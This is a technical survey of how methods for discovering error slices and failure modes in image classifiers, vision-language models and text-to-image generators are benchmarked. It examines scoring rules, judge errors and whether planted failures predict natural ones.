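This benchmark can test the causal claim because the cause is known. Some dependencies are deliberately unusual. For example, one apron detector favours aprons worn by men. SAIA's explanations predicted these models' scores less well than the scores of models with familiar dependencies, so SAIA probably relies partly on associations its language model learned in training.

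GESD, the benchmark released with *GH-ESD*, starts from real errors. Three computer vision researchers studied the combined mistakes of four object detectors and a segmentation model on about 12,000 images, and described 42 slices, 21 for each task. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these descriptions. The team then replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, so the benchmark leaves out the unexplained errors that an engineer would also have to deal with.

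### Precision@k on ten images

The usual score for these tests is precision@k, most often with *k* = 10:

$$\text{precision@}k=\frac{|\text{true slice}\cap\text{top }k\text{ images}|}{k}$$

Suppose the planted slice is blond men and a method discovers two slices. Seven of the top ten images in the first slice show blond men, so its precision@10 is 0.7. The second has only four in its top ten and scores 0.4. Eyuboglu and colleagues match each planted slice to the discovered slice with the highest score, so the method scores 0.7 on this planted slice.

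This calculation doesn't use the slice's name, so a slice named "wearing a tie" could still score 0.7. On the most strongly biased version of NICO++, changing the language model that wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses hardly affected Precision@10, but changing the model that matched images to those hypotheses raised it from 0.51 with SigLIP to 0.71 with GPT-4o.

Scoring only the best match also rewards methods that return long lists. Suppose a fifth of a classifier's errors belong to the planted slice, and a method returns random groups of ten errors. The table shows the average score of its best group.

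| Random groups returned | Average precision@10 of the best group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 102 | 0.55 |
| 3,666 | 0.72 |

The last two rows use the numbers of slices that GH-ESD and HiBug2 returned on GESD's detection task. HiBug2's long list should have helped its score, though the table doesn't show by how much, because real slices aren't random groups and often overlap. Even so, its precision@10 was only 0.63, compared with 0.73 for GH-ESD. Adapted versions of HiBug and FACTS scored 0.31 and 0.28. FACTS was at a disadvantage because it works on whole images, so the adaptation counted a picture as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong.

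Researchers could remove this advantage by choosing the best match on one half of the test images and scoring it on the other.

A high score can also be easy to get. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of those on water. If the test set has equal numbers of both, 40 of every 45 misclassified waterbirds are on land. Picking ten of these errors at random would then give an average precision@10 of 0.89 without any clustering. This probably explains why a baseline that only sorted images by their true and predicted labels did better than Domino on correlation slices in photographs.

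Across all 1,235 settings, Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its first-choice name was right in 35% to 41% of the tests on photographs, depending on the type of slice.

### When a model has several blindspots

Unlike precision@k, SpotCheck measures how much of a true slice, or blindspot, a method finds and how many of the method's other slices are false alarms. A discovered group belongs to a blindspot if at least 80% of its images come from that blindspot. A method finds the blindspot if the groups that belong to it together cover at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of blindspots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of discovered groups that belong to no blindspot.

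Suppose a blindspot has 100 images and a method returns three groups. The first has 50 images, 45 of them from the blindspot. The second has 50 different images, 40 of them from the blindspot. The third has 60 images, 30 of them from the blindspot. The first two groups belong to the blindspot and together cover 85% of it, so the method has found it. The third group is a false discovery even though half its images are from the blindspot, so the false discovery rate is one in three.

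Plumb and colleagues compared four methods on 100 sets of synthetic scenes. Spotlight searches the classifier's representation space for dense regions with high loss. Barlow fits a decision tree to features from a network trained to resist small changes to the image. PlaneSpot, their own method, compresses the classifier's representation to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits a Gaussian mixture model. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

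They also planted blindspots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in MS-COCO photographs, again by using wrong labels. For these, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic scenes | False discovery rate, synthetic scenes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
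| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are because they exclude cases in which a method found no blindspot. This probably affects Barlow's score most, since Barlow missed more than half the blindspots.

As the number of blindspots rose from one to three, all four methods found a smaller share of them and returned more false discoveries. Many of these failures occurred because a method merged several blindspots into one group. A name for such a group can describe at most one of the blindspots well. Plumb and colleagues point out that Domino's benchmark tests only models with a single planted failure, so its results may be too optimistic for models with several.

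A method's settings also matter. Two versions of Spotlight did almost equally well on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow blindspots. Plumb and colleagues tuned every method on 20 additional sets of scenes where they knew the answers, which an engineer with a new classifier can't do.

### Measuring coherence without a known answer

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a score that needs no planted slice. Their software links each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's vector space. The compactness of a slice *S* is

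$$\text{MC}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}$$

where *q_ij* is 1 if image *j* is one of the nearest neighbours of image *i*, and 0 otherwise. If four images have 3, 2, 2 and 1 of their nearest neighbours inside the slice, its compactness is 8/4 = 2. Larger slices can contain more neighbours, so Yu and colleagues compare slices of equal size.

Their method, MCSD, looks for a slice that is compact and has a high loss. It gives each image a weight *w_i* between 0 and 1 and maximises

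$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

where *ℓ_i* is the classifier's loss on image *i*, λ sets the importance of compactness and α is the largest share of the dataset that the slice may contain. The table shows the results on dcbench, with precision@10 first and compactness second.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
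|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0.32 / 4.78 | 0.29 / 2.67 | 0.43 / 4.20 |
| Domino | 0.36 / 4.14 | 0.53 / 4.06 | 0.52 / 5.53 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 / 2.93 | 0.18 / 1.59 | 0.29 / 3.30 |
| MCSD | 0.47 / 6.22 | 0.61 / 7.81 | 0.61 / 8.71 |

MCSD's lead in compactness is unsurprising, since it optimises that score directly. Its lead in precision@10 is better evidence because the planted labels are independent of compactness. The two scores rank the methods in the same order, except that Domino and Spotlight switch places on correlation slices. Yu and colleagues take this agreement as support for the compactness score, but without MCSD the comparison involves only three methods.

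PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck and last on dcbench. In both papers, the researchers' own new method scored highest. Details of the evaluation can matter as much as the choice of method. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported a precision@10 of 0.64 for Domino on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, while Yu and colleagues measured about 0.52. The settings may have differed, but the gap is about as large as MCSD's lead over Domino.

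A compact slice doesn't necessarily have a useful name. Twenty nearly identical photographs would be very compact, but their only shared attribute might be the room they were taken in. In CelebA's non-blond class, MCSD found a slice of mostly women in vintage-style portraits. The classifier was 75.7% accurate on this slice, compared with 98.2% on the whole class. The lower figure applies only to the images MCSD selected, and accuracy on vintage portraits in general could be much higher.

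Konforti and colleagues also score slices without a known answer, to help engineers decide which to examine first. Their score for CB-SLICE combines how close together a slice's images are with how often the classifier gives them the same wrong label, and it is reduced for very small slices. Label agreement is less useful when there are only two classes, because all misclassified waterbirds then have the same wrong label, whatever caused the errors.

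### Comparing methods across datasets

The GH-ESD paper has the broadest comparison of precision@10. In the table, "failure directions" is the method of Jain and colleagues, and the two ViG versions add ViG-Bias's heatmaps to FACTS and B2T.

| Method | NICO++ 95% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 75% | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViG-FACTS | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
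| FACTS | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| LADDER | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Domino | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Failure directions | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| ViG-B2T | – | – | – | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| B2T | – | – | – | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Four methods have a perfect score on Waterbirds, so it can no longer separate the best ones. NICO++ separates them much better. The score of 0.19 for failure directions is about what one would expect from a method that returns one slice per class, because each of the five bias-conflicting contexts would make up a fifth of that slice if they were mixed equally.

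This table comes from the GH-ESD paper, so it isn't an independent comparison. Most of the rival scores are copied from the original papers, and only LADDER on NICO++ was run for this table. The methods may therefore have examined different classifiers or used different scoring rules. CelebA has a single planted slice, so one run scored on ten images can only give a multiple of 0.1. The scores of 0.85 and 0.64 must therefore be averages over several runs or slices.

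Small differences in the table mean little. On CelebA, the difference between 0.90 and 1.00 could come from a single image. NICO++ has 30 slices, or 300 images at ten per slice. Even if all 300 were independent, the difference between 0.69 for GH-ESD and 0.62 for FACTS would be less than two standard errors. GH-ESD also had an advantage because its task description listed the six contexts. The much larger difference between FACTS and Domino is harder to explain by chance.

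### Scoring the words

A method that finds the right images still has to name them correctly. The simplest test is whether the name exactly matches the planted one. Eyuboglu and colleagues relax this by also accepting synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Matching words this way is objective, but it can reject a good description that uses different words. For example, an engineer who planted "forest" would probably accept "many trees in the background".

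CLIP similarity is more flexible. Researchers can measure how close the vector of the proposed name is to that of the correct one, or use CLIP to rank a short list of captions. But no fixed similarity threshold separates correct names from incorrect ones, and the scale can change with the scoring model, as it did when Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with BLIP-2. If CLIP also chose the name, scoring with CLIP may repeat the mistake. Phrases with opposite meanings, such as "bird on water" and "bird away from water", can also have similar vectors.

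A language model can compare meanings more directly. GPT-4 picked SAIA's explanations over rival ones about 60% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often SAIA was right, because GPT-4 had to pick one even if both were wrong. Li and colleagues repeated each comparison ten times, which reduces random variation but wouldn't remove a consistent bias toward, say, longer explanations.

For GESD, Gemini 2.5 Pro matches each name to one of the correct descriptions or rejects it. It is instructed to accept a match only if the name and description have the same objects, context, conditions and actions. If it wrongly accepted 1% of names, there would be about one false match among GH-ESD's 102 names and 37 among HiBug2's 3,666. Those false matches could raise HiBug2's recall, because a correct description needs only one match to count as found.

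The best evidence about the reliability of such judges is GPT-4's fairly close agreement with people on VisDiffBench. That test compared fairly clean sets of images, so this result may not apply to descriptions of partly hidden bicycles. To check a judge on a new task, researchers could have people grade samples of both the names it accepted and the names it rejected, without seeing which method produced them.

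Li and colleagues also use a predictiveness score, which doesn't compare words. Like SAIA's check of its own explanations, it uses 20 generated images. The score is the share of those images for which the explanation correctly predicts whether the detector's score is high or low. A wrong name can still do well if the image generator links it to the right one. For a bird detector that depends on beaches, "near the sea" might predict the detector's scores almost as well as "on a beach". Even the correct explanation can fall short of 100%, so Li and colleagues use its predictiveness score as the upper limit for comparison.

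### Do planted slices predict success on natural ones?

Planted failures are often much stronger than natural ones. In SpotCheck, accuracy falls from about 99% outside a blindspot to almost zero inside it, while an engineer may be looking for a drop of 20 points. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that weak planted slices are particularly hard to discover, so success on strong ones may not predict success on typical failures.

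The way researchers plant a failure can also favour some methods. A classifier has to learn to recognise scenes with both a square and a circle to get every one of them wrong. Its internal representation will then probably place those scenes close together, which helps PlaneSpot and Spotlight because they search that representation. A classifier that fails on a rare group because it has seen few examples may never have learned to distinguish that group. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blindspots planted with wrong labels differ from natural ones.

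Their own results show that scores can change even when the planting method stays the same. With photographs instead of synthetic scenes, PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 0.88 to 0.48 despite the lower thresholds, and Domino overtook Spotlight. But the methods still did worse with several blindspots and with more specific ones. Planted slices therefore seem more useful for learning what makes discovery difficult than for predicting how often a method will succeed.

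PlaneSpot beat Domino on planted failures in both synthetic scenes and photographs. In the user study of natural failures by Johnson and colleagues, however, people's descriptions held up more often for Domino's slices than for PlaneSpot's. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the order reverses on natural failures, but it gives no support to choosing PlaneSpot because of its benchmark scores.

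GESD comes closer to natural failures, but its experts could include only errors they noticed and could describe, so a method would get no credit for finding a real failure they had overlooked. An engineer can partly make up for this by planting a few weak failures of different kinds in a copy of the actual training data, then running the method on classifiers trained with and without them. This gives a rough idea of what the method misses in this kind of data, but the engineer still needs to use new images to check the names the method returns for the original classifier.

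## Finding failures of vision-language and text-to-image models without a fixed list

A classifier's errors are easy to count because each image has one correct label from a short list. A vision-language model that answers questions can reply in any words, and a text-to-image model can produce many different correct pictures of "a dog on a beach". Each output therefore has to be judged individually, usually by another model when there are thousands.

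An error slice is a group of images and questions for a model that answers questions, and a group of prompts for an image generator. Each prompt has its own error rate because the generator produces a different image every time.

The judge may also share the tested model's faults. Many image generators process the prompt with CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP barely distinguishes "a few books" from "many books", the generator may draw a full shelf when asked for a few books, and a judge based on CLIP may accept the picture.

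### How many failures come from the judge

Suppose an image generator draws 1,000 faultless pictures, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good pictures. The judge then reports 50 failures, although there are none. More generally, if *f* is the true failure rate, *a* the share of good outputs that the judge rejects and *m* the share of bad outputs that it accepts, the reported failure rate is

$$r=(1-m)f+a(1-f)$$

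If 100 of the 1,000 pictures are bad and the judge accepts a fifth of the bad ones, it reports 80 real failures and 45 false ones. An engineer can estimate *a* and *m* by having people grade a sample, then solve for *f*, as with captioning errors. This corrects the total number of failures but doesn't show which of the reported failures are false.

Judge errors are more misleading when the misjudged images share an attribute. If all 50 false failures in the first example come from 60 pictures of oval cakes, "oval cake" looks like an error slice with a failure rate of 83%.

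### Sentences that CLIP confuses

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes MultiMon, a method that can start finding failures without a judge by looking for different requests that a system treats as the same. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" have almost the same CLIP vector, a generator that relies on this vector will probably draw at least one of them incorrectly.

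The software compares all pairs of sentences in a collection of captions. It keeps the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those that DistilRoBERTa, a separate language model, scores as different in meaning. GPT-4 reads these pairs and describes general kinds of failure, such as ignoring quantifiers. It then writes 82 new pairs for each kind, and the software counts how many have a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

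GPT-4 found 14 kinds of failure, including negation, numbers and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs passed the threshold. When language models were not given the 150 pairs, they named only 2 of the 14 kinds, and an average of 29.3% of the new pairs passed. The names therefore depend much more on CLIP's behaviour than on a language model's prior knowledge of such systems.

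High similarity between two sentences doesn't guarantee a wrong picture, because the same picture may be right for both. For example, a still picture can't show whether a wind turbine is turning. Two of the researchers therefore checked pictures from Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion without knowing which method had produced each pair of prompts. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of 100 MultiMon pairs, compared with 20% of 100 pairs from a version that started with random captions. Only around 65% of pairs with a similarity of about 0.88 led to a wrong picture.

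The software can miss failures because of the second language model, DistilRoBERTa. If DistilRoBERTa also gives similar vectors to two sentences with different meanings, the software discards the pair as a paraphrase and doesn't pass it to GPT-4.

### Exploring CLIP's associations by hand

Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, let a person look for groups of images that CLIP associates with a word. The user enters a plain caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a second caption, such as "a photo of a CEO". The software takes the 3,000 images closest to the plain caption and ranks them by similarity to each caption. An image's score is

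$$\Delta C=P_{\text{CEO}}-P_{\text{person}}$$

where *P* is the share of the images that fit the caption no better than this one does. An image at the 50th percentile for "person" and the 80th for "CEO" scores 0.30. The software clusters images that look alike and have similar scores, and the user collects clusters into a slice, such as "men in suits".

VLSlice also shows clusters that look similar to the user's slice but have scores of the opposite sign. In one example, "glasses" was too broad a name for a slice because the slice contained mostly men and had a positive score, while a cluster of women with glasses had a negative score.

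In a study with 22 people experienced in machine learning, those using VLSlice collected about 85 more images per task than those using a plain ranked list. Their slices were also more coherent, as measured by whether annotators could spot images swapped in from other slices. The number of slices didn't differ significantly. People using the plain list rated their confidence at 5.45 out of 7, almost as high as the 5.73 for VLSlice, even though their slices were less coherent.

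The annotators checked coherence, not errors, because the images have no correct "CEO" label. The score measures an association, and a person has to decide whether it is harmful. CLIP also retrieves the 3,000 images, so if it can't count, a search for "two people" returns the wrong pictures. Slyman and colleagues therefore warn against treating an empty search as evidence that CLIP has no bias.

### Finding the part of the image that misleads the model

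Companies and hospitals often fine-tune CLIP-style models on their own small datasets, from which the models can easily learn spurious attributes. To find these attributes, *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) cuts labelled images into regions, embeds each region with the fine-tuned model and clusters the embeddings. One cluster might contain flowers and another butterflies.

For each cluster, the software looks at misclassified images from classes on which the model does worse when the cluster is present. In each image, it finds the region that best fits the wrong label and checks whether that region belongs to the cluster. It drops clusters that account for less than a quarter of these errors in every class, and ranks the others by

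$$G=\sum_y w_y\,\lvert p_{\text{in}}^{y}-p_{\text{out}}^{y}\rvert,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}^{y},n_{\text{out}}^{y})}{n_{\text{in}}^{y}+n_{\text{out}}^{y}}$$

Here *p* is the accuracy on images of class *y* with or without the feature, and *n* is the number of such images. Suppose the model recognises 90% of 100 butterflies with flowers and 50% of 300 without. The weight is 0.5, so this class contributes 0.20. The weight keeps a feature found in only two or three images from ranking first.

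Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 models with planted correlations. Of the top ten regions in its first-ranked cluster, 61.8% contained the planted feature. The paper reports this as a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, which was a random ranking that scored 21.2%. Domino and the three other methods scored slightly below random, perhaps because several of them were designed for whole images. RaVL also received the correct region boxes, so its score doesn't reflect errors in finding regions. The test needed no judge because the datasets label each region.

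RaVL returns a cluster of image regions, and a person has to name it. For an ordinary CLIP model, one cluster showed shop signs, and the model's accuracy on fast food restaurants was 48.2 points higher when a sign was present. A medical version of CLIP recognised enlarged hearts 15.3 points more often when the X-ray showed metal clips from the patient's clothing. The clips are clearly irrelevant to the diagnosis, but a sign may be the best evidence that a building is a fast food restaurant.

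The researchers also conclude that all 12 ready-made models they tested had learned spurious correlations, because *G* was above zero for each. This is weak evidence, since *G* sums absolute differences, so chance alone would almost always make it positive.

### Misleading cues in question answering

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Seeing What's Not There*, tests models that answer questions about images, but needs no judge because it asks only whether an object is present. It has GPT-4 list 32 things that often appear near the object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. It then filters the list and uses the object detector OWLv2 to rank images by how clearly each listed thing appears. The tested model answers three yes-or-no questions about the object in the highest- and lowest-ranked images.

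They repeat this with images that don't contain the object, to see whether the cue makes the model report the object anyway. For each object, they keep the cue with the largest difference. The table shows the average results on COCO.

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | Object falsely reported, cue present | Object falsely reported, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
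| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Keeping the largest difference exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model recognises an object 90% of the time regardless of the cue. With 100 images in each group and one answer per image, the largest of 32 independent differences would average about 9 points by chance. The actual difference due to chance is probably smaller, because the filters remove some cues and each image gets three answers. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found that chance alone didn't explain them. Still, testing the chosen cues on new images would give a fairer estimate of the size of the effects.

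People agreed with the detector about whether a cue was present in 93% of the sampled COCO images and 90% of those from ImageNet. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with human labels and got similar gaps. However, the labels for the object itself can be incomplete. The researchers left out three kinds of object, including keyboards, because COCO's annotators often hadn't marked them. If some fire hydrants are also unmarked, more of them will be in streets than in kitchens, and the model's correct reports of them would be counted as false reports caused by the street.

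The pictures with and without a cue also differ in other ways, so this isn't a counterfactual test like those for classifiers. In a related experiment, the researchers removed the parts of the input that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. Both figures are probably inflated because the model doesn't normally receive incomplete inputs.

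Naming the strongest cue for each object in the prompt did not eliminate the difference in recognition. Telling three models to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised false reports when the cue was present, from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA.

### Training a model to ask difficult questions

Yes-or-no questions about objects can't reveal failures in counting or reading. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, therefore train one vision-language model, the questioner, to write questions that another model gets wrong. The questioner receives an image and writes two questions, the tested model answers them, and a third model judges both questions and answers. The reward for a question is

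$$R=\lambda_1(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{wording}})\,V(1-C)-\lambda_2(1-V)$$

*V* is 1 if the question is valid. A valid question must be clear and have one answer that depends on the image. *C* is 1 if the tested model answers correctly, so a question gets a positive reward only if it is valid and the model answers it incorrectly. The two δ terms are larger when the question differs from earlier ones that exposed a failure, and the constants λ set the size of the reward and the penalty. The wording term is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of earlier questions in a stored list that start with the same two words. If nine stored questions start with "How many", the term is 0.1 for the next question that does.

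During training, the questioner generates several sets of questions for each image, and those with above-average rewards are made more likely. Without the two δ terms, the tested model failed on 66.7% of valid questions, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates. With them, the failure rate was 47.6%, and the questions covered more skills. The failure rate was 32.2% with an untrained questioner and 39.9% with ConMe, the best method without reinforcement learning. The tested model and the questioner were both Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

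To measure these rates, Jain and colleagues replaced the training judge with Gemini 3 Flash. It agreed with people on 80% of 2,000 decisions about whether a question was valid, but on only 75% of 1,200 decisions about whether the answer was wrong. Judge errors could make the trained questioner appear better than ConMe even if both found failures equally often. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong for both, and the judge misses a quarter of these. If it also rejects 25% of correct answers to ConMe's questions but 36% of correct answers to the trained questioner's longer ones, the reported failure rates would be 40% and 48%, almost exactly the published figures. The researchers report that their human study confirmed the improvement, which is better evidence than the overall agreement rate.

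In a separate step, a vision-language model lists the skills needed for each question, software clusters these skills, and a language model names the clusters. The failure rate for "sign recognition" was 49.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest model tested. But the questioner wrote those questions to cause mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how often the model misreads signs in ordinary use.

A skill label also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026), one model mistakes the Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City and so places it in Beijing. Another recognises a pale tussock moth but gets its native region wrong. Better pictures might help with the first mistake but not the second.

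Vo and colleagues separate these cases with follow-up questions. They ask whether the picture shows the correct entity, then repeat the question with three wrong names. A model that always answers yes fails this check, and one that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of passing. If the model passes but answered the original question wrongly, they ask that question again with the entity's name included. A correct answer then suggests that the model had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. A language model grades the answers by comparing them with the correct one, which makes grading easier. The researchers warn that these labels don't establish a single cause for each error.

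### Biases that no single picture shows

A text-to-image model can be biased even when every picture fits its prompt, for example if 95 of 100 pictures for "a doctor" show men. OpenBias and *TIBET* (2023) look for such biases without a fixed list. A language model proposes attributes that might be skewed for a given prompt, such as sex or age. The text-to-image model then generates many pictures, and a question-answering model records the attribute in each one.

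Judge error can also create a bias. If half of 1,000 doctors are women and the question-answering model labels 10% of the women as men, it counts 550 men and 450 women. TIBET uses GPT-3, MiniGPT-v2 and CLIP, and its developers warn that these models' biases can cause wrong detections. They ran user studies and a sensitivity analysis to measure the effect.

The language model can also overlook an attribute. *MineTheGap* (2025), a rival method, tested OpenBias on 200 prompts that MineTheGap had scored as biased. OpenBias proposed only 19 different biases across all of them. For a hedgehog in a rattan basket, it proposed the type of animal and the basket's material, then dropped both because the prompt already specified them. Dropping them was reasonable, but it left no attribute to test, so OpenBias would miss the bias if all the pictures showed the hedgehog in the same pose.

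*AutoDebias* (2025), another competing method, reports a detection accuracy of 91.6% for itself and 31.1% for OpenBias. The test included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias wasn't designed to detect. Both comparisons use test material chosen by OpenBias's competitors, so they are better evidence of what OpenBias can miss than of how often it misses something.

### Searching a tree of prompts

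*Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FailureAtlas, a method that looks for prompts an image generator can't follow. Its search is similar to that of HiBug2, which some of the same researchers developed. A language model and two collections of prompts and captions supply 758 things to draw and 437 attributes. This list is fixed, so the method can't find failures outside it.

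The first layer of the search contains single things, such as "dog". The second layer adds an attribute, as in "jumping dog", and the third adds another from a different category. A language model removes implausible combinations, leaving about 7.36 million prompts. The generator draws 25 pictures for each prompt it tests. Qwen2-VL-72B then answers multiple-choice questions about the thing and its attributes. A prompt counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match it.

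If a prompt fails, the software skips all the longer prompts below it. A generator that can't draw a dog will probably struggle with a jumping dog too, and the shorter prompt is a more useful name for the failure. This pruning reduced the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 4.2% of its original size. The assumption can be wrong when an extra word makes a prompt clearer. The developers say "a red strawberry" may be easier than "a strawberry", but they consider such cases rare.

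| Layer | Stable Diffusion 1.5: slices / prompts tested | Share | SDXL Turbo: slices / prompts tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing only | 162 / 758 | 21.3% | 91 / 758 | 12.0% |
| One attribute | 113,418 / 134,816 | 84.1% | 108,111 / 150,170 | 72.0% |
| Two attributes | 133,850 / 303,893 | 44.0% | 331,740 / 889,487 | 37.3% |
| Total | 247,430 / 439,467 | 56.3% | 439,942 / 1,040,415 | 42.3% |

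SDXL Turbo has more slices even though it fails less often in every layer. Because more of its short prompts succeed, the software then tests more long ones. The number of slices therefore doesn't show which generator is better.

A slice here is also weaker than the usual error slice, because the prompt doesn't have to score worse than others. When 84.1% of prompts with one attribute score below 80%, a prompt that scores 75% may be better than most. The added attribute doesn't need to make much difference either. If 20 of 25 pictures are right for the shorter prompt and 19 are right for the longer one, the longer prompt becomes a slice because of a single picture.

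Chance matters near the threshold. If each picture gets one verdict and the generator succeeds 85% of the time, the success rate measured on 25 pictures would fall below 80% in about 16% of cases. Chen and colleagues found that drawing more than 25 pictures changed success rates by less than 0.6 percentage points on average, but for a prompt with a true success rate of 80%, the standard error with 25 pictures is 8 points.

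The judge's errors are the larger concern. People agreed with it on 96% of the things and 84% of the attributes (86% according to the appendix). If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of good pictures at random, a faultless prompt would be wrongly counted as an error slice about once in 800 cases. If it rejected 16%, this would happen in one case out of five. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which rejection rate is closer to the truth, because disagreements include both rejected good pictures and accepted bad ones.

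Errors by the judge on a single attribute would add many false slices at once. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the software tested an average of about 300 prompts per attribute in the second layer. If the judge can't recognise one attribute, such as an unusual style of lighting, most of the prompts for that attribute could count as failures. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions come from the same category as the right one, so some may describe the picture equally well.

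The full search for Stable Diffusion 1.5 required about 11 million images. To find failures sooner, the software uses a small model trained on earlier results to predict which prompts are likely to fail. With this model, it found 10,000 slices in the third layer after testing about 12,500 prompts.

The researchers looked for a cause by counting how often each thing and attribute appeared in a million examples from the generator's training data. The ones it drew badly were rarer on average, but it also failed on "badminton" and "sensor", which were fairly common. Rare things may also be harder to draw for other reasons, and nobody retrained the generator with more examples of them, so the evidence supports only a correlation.

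### Do the failures persist in later models?

Some of the failures MultiMon found also appeared in newer generators. Tong and colleagues tested 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper on DALL·E 3, which came out later, and on DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder. The failure rates were 69.3% and 70.8%, respectively. These prompts had already served as examples of failure, so these rates don't measure how often new prompts of the same kind would fail. When they searched DeepFloyd's text encoder directly, they also found confusions that CLIP didn't have, such as ambiguous pronouns.

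As measured by SpurLens, the average difference in recognition on COCO was 15.2 points for Qwen2-VL and 10.5 for the newer Qwen3.5, but on a subset of ImageNet it was 6.7 for Qwen2-VL and 13.8 for Qwen3.5. Hosseini and colleagues caution against using these figures to compare models directly, partly because the chosen cues can differ between models, but Qwen3.5 clearly still relies on spurious cues.

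In the questioner study, some weaknesses shrank much more than others between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-8B. With the smaller questioner, the failure rate for spotting fine differences fell from 58.2% to 12.2%, while the rate for recognising logos fell only from 56.6% to 49.3%. A larger questioner raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall failure rate from 29.4% to 39.0%, so a low failure rate may mean that the questions were too easy.

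FailureAtlas gives only selected examples as evidence on newer generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, though it could draw a purple one. Flux.1-dev often failed to draw a grey camera but could draw cameras in other colours. The paper gives no overall failure rates for these two generators.

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) covers far more generators and tracks how their biases changed over time. It measures general properties, such as how unevenly a generator's pictures are distributed, so it can't show whether a specific failure found by another method has disappeared.

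The newest model tested in these studies is Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, and most of the others are older or of similar size, so the results may not apply to the largest current models. To check whether a named failure persists in a new model, an engineer can run the same prompts or questions on it with the same judge. People should then recheck a sample of the verdicts, because a judge that worked on the old model's pictures may make different mistakes on the new model's.
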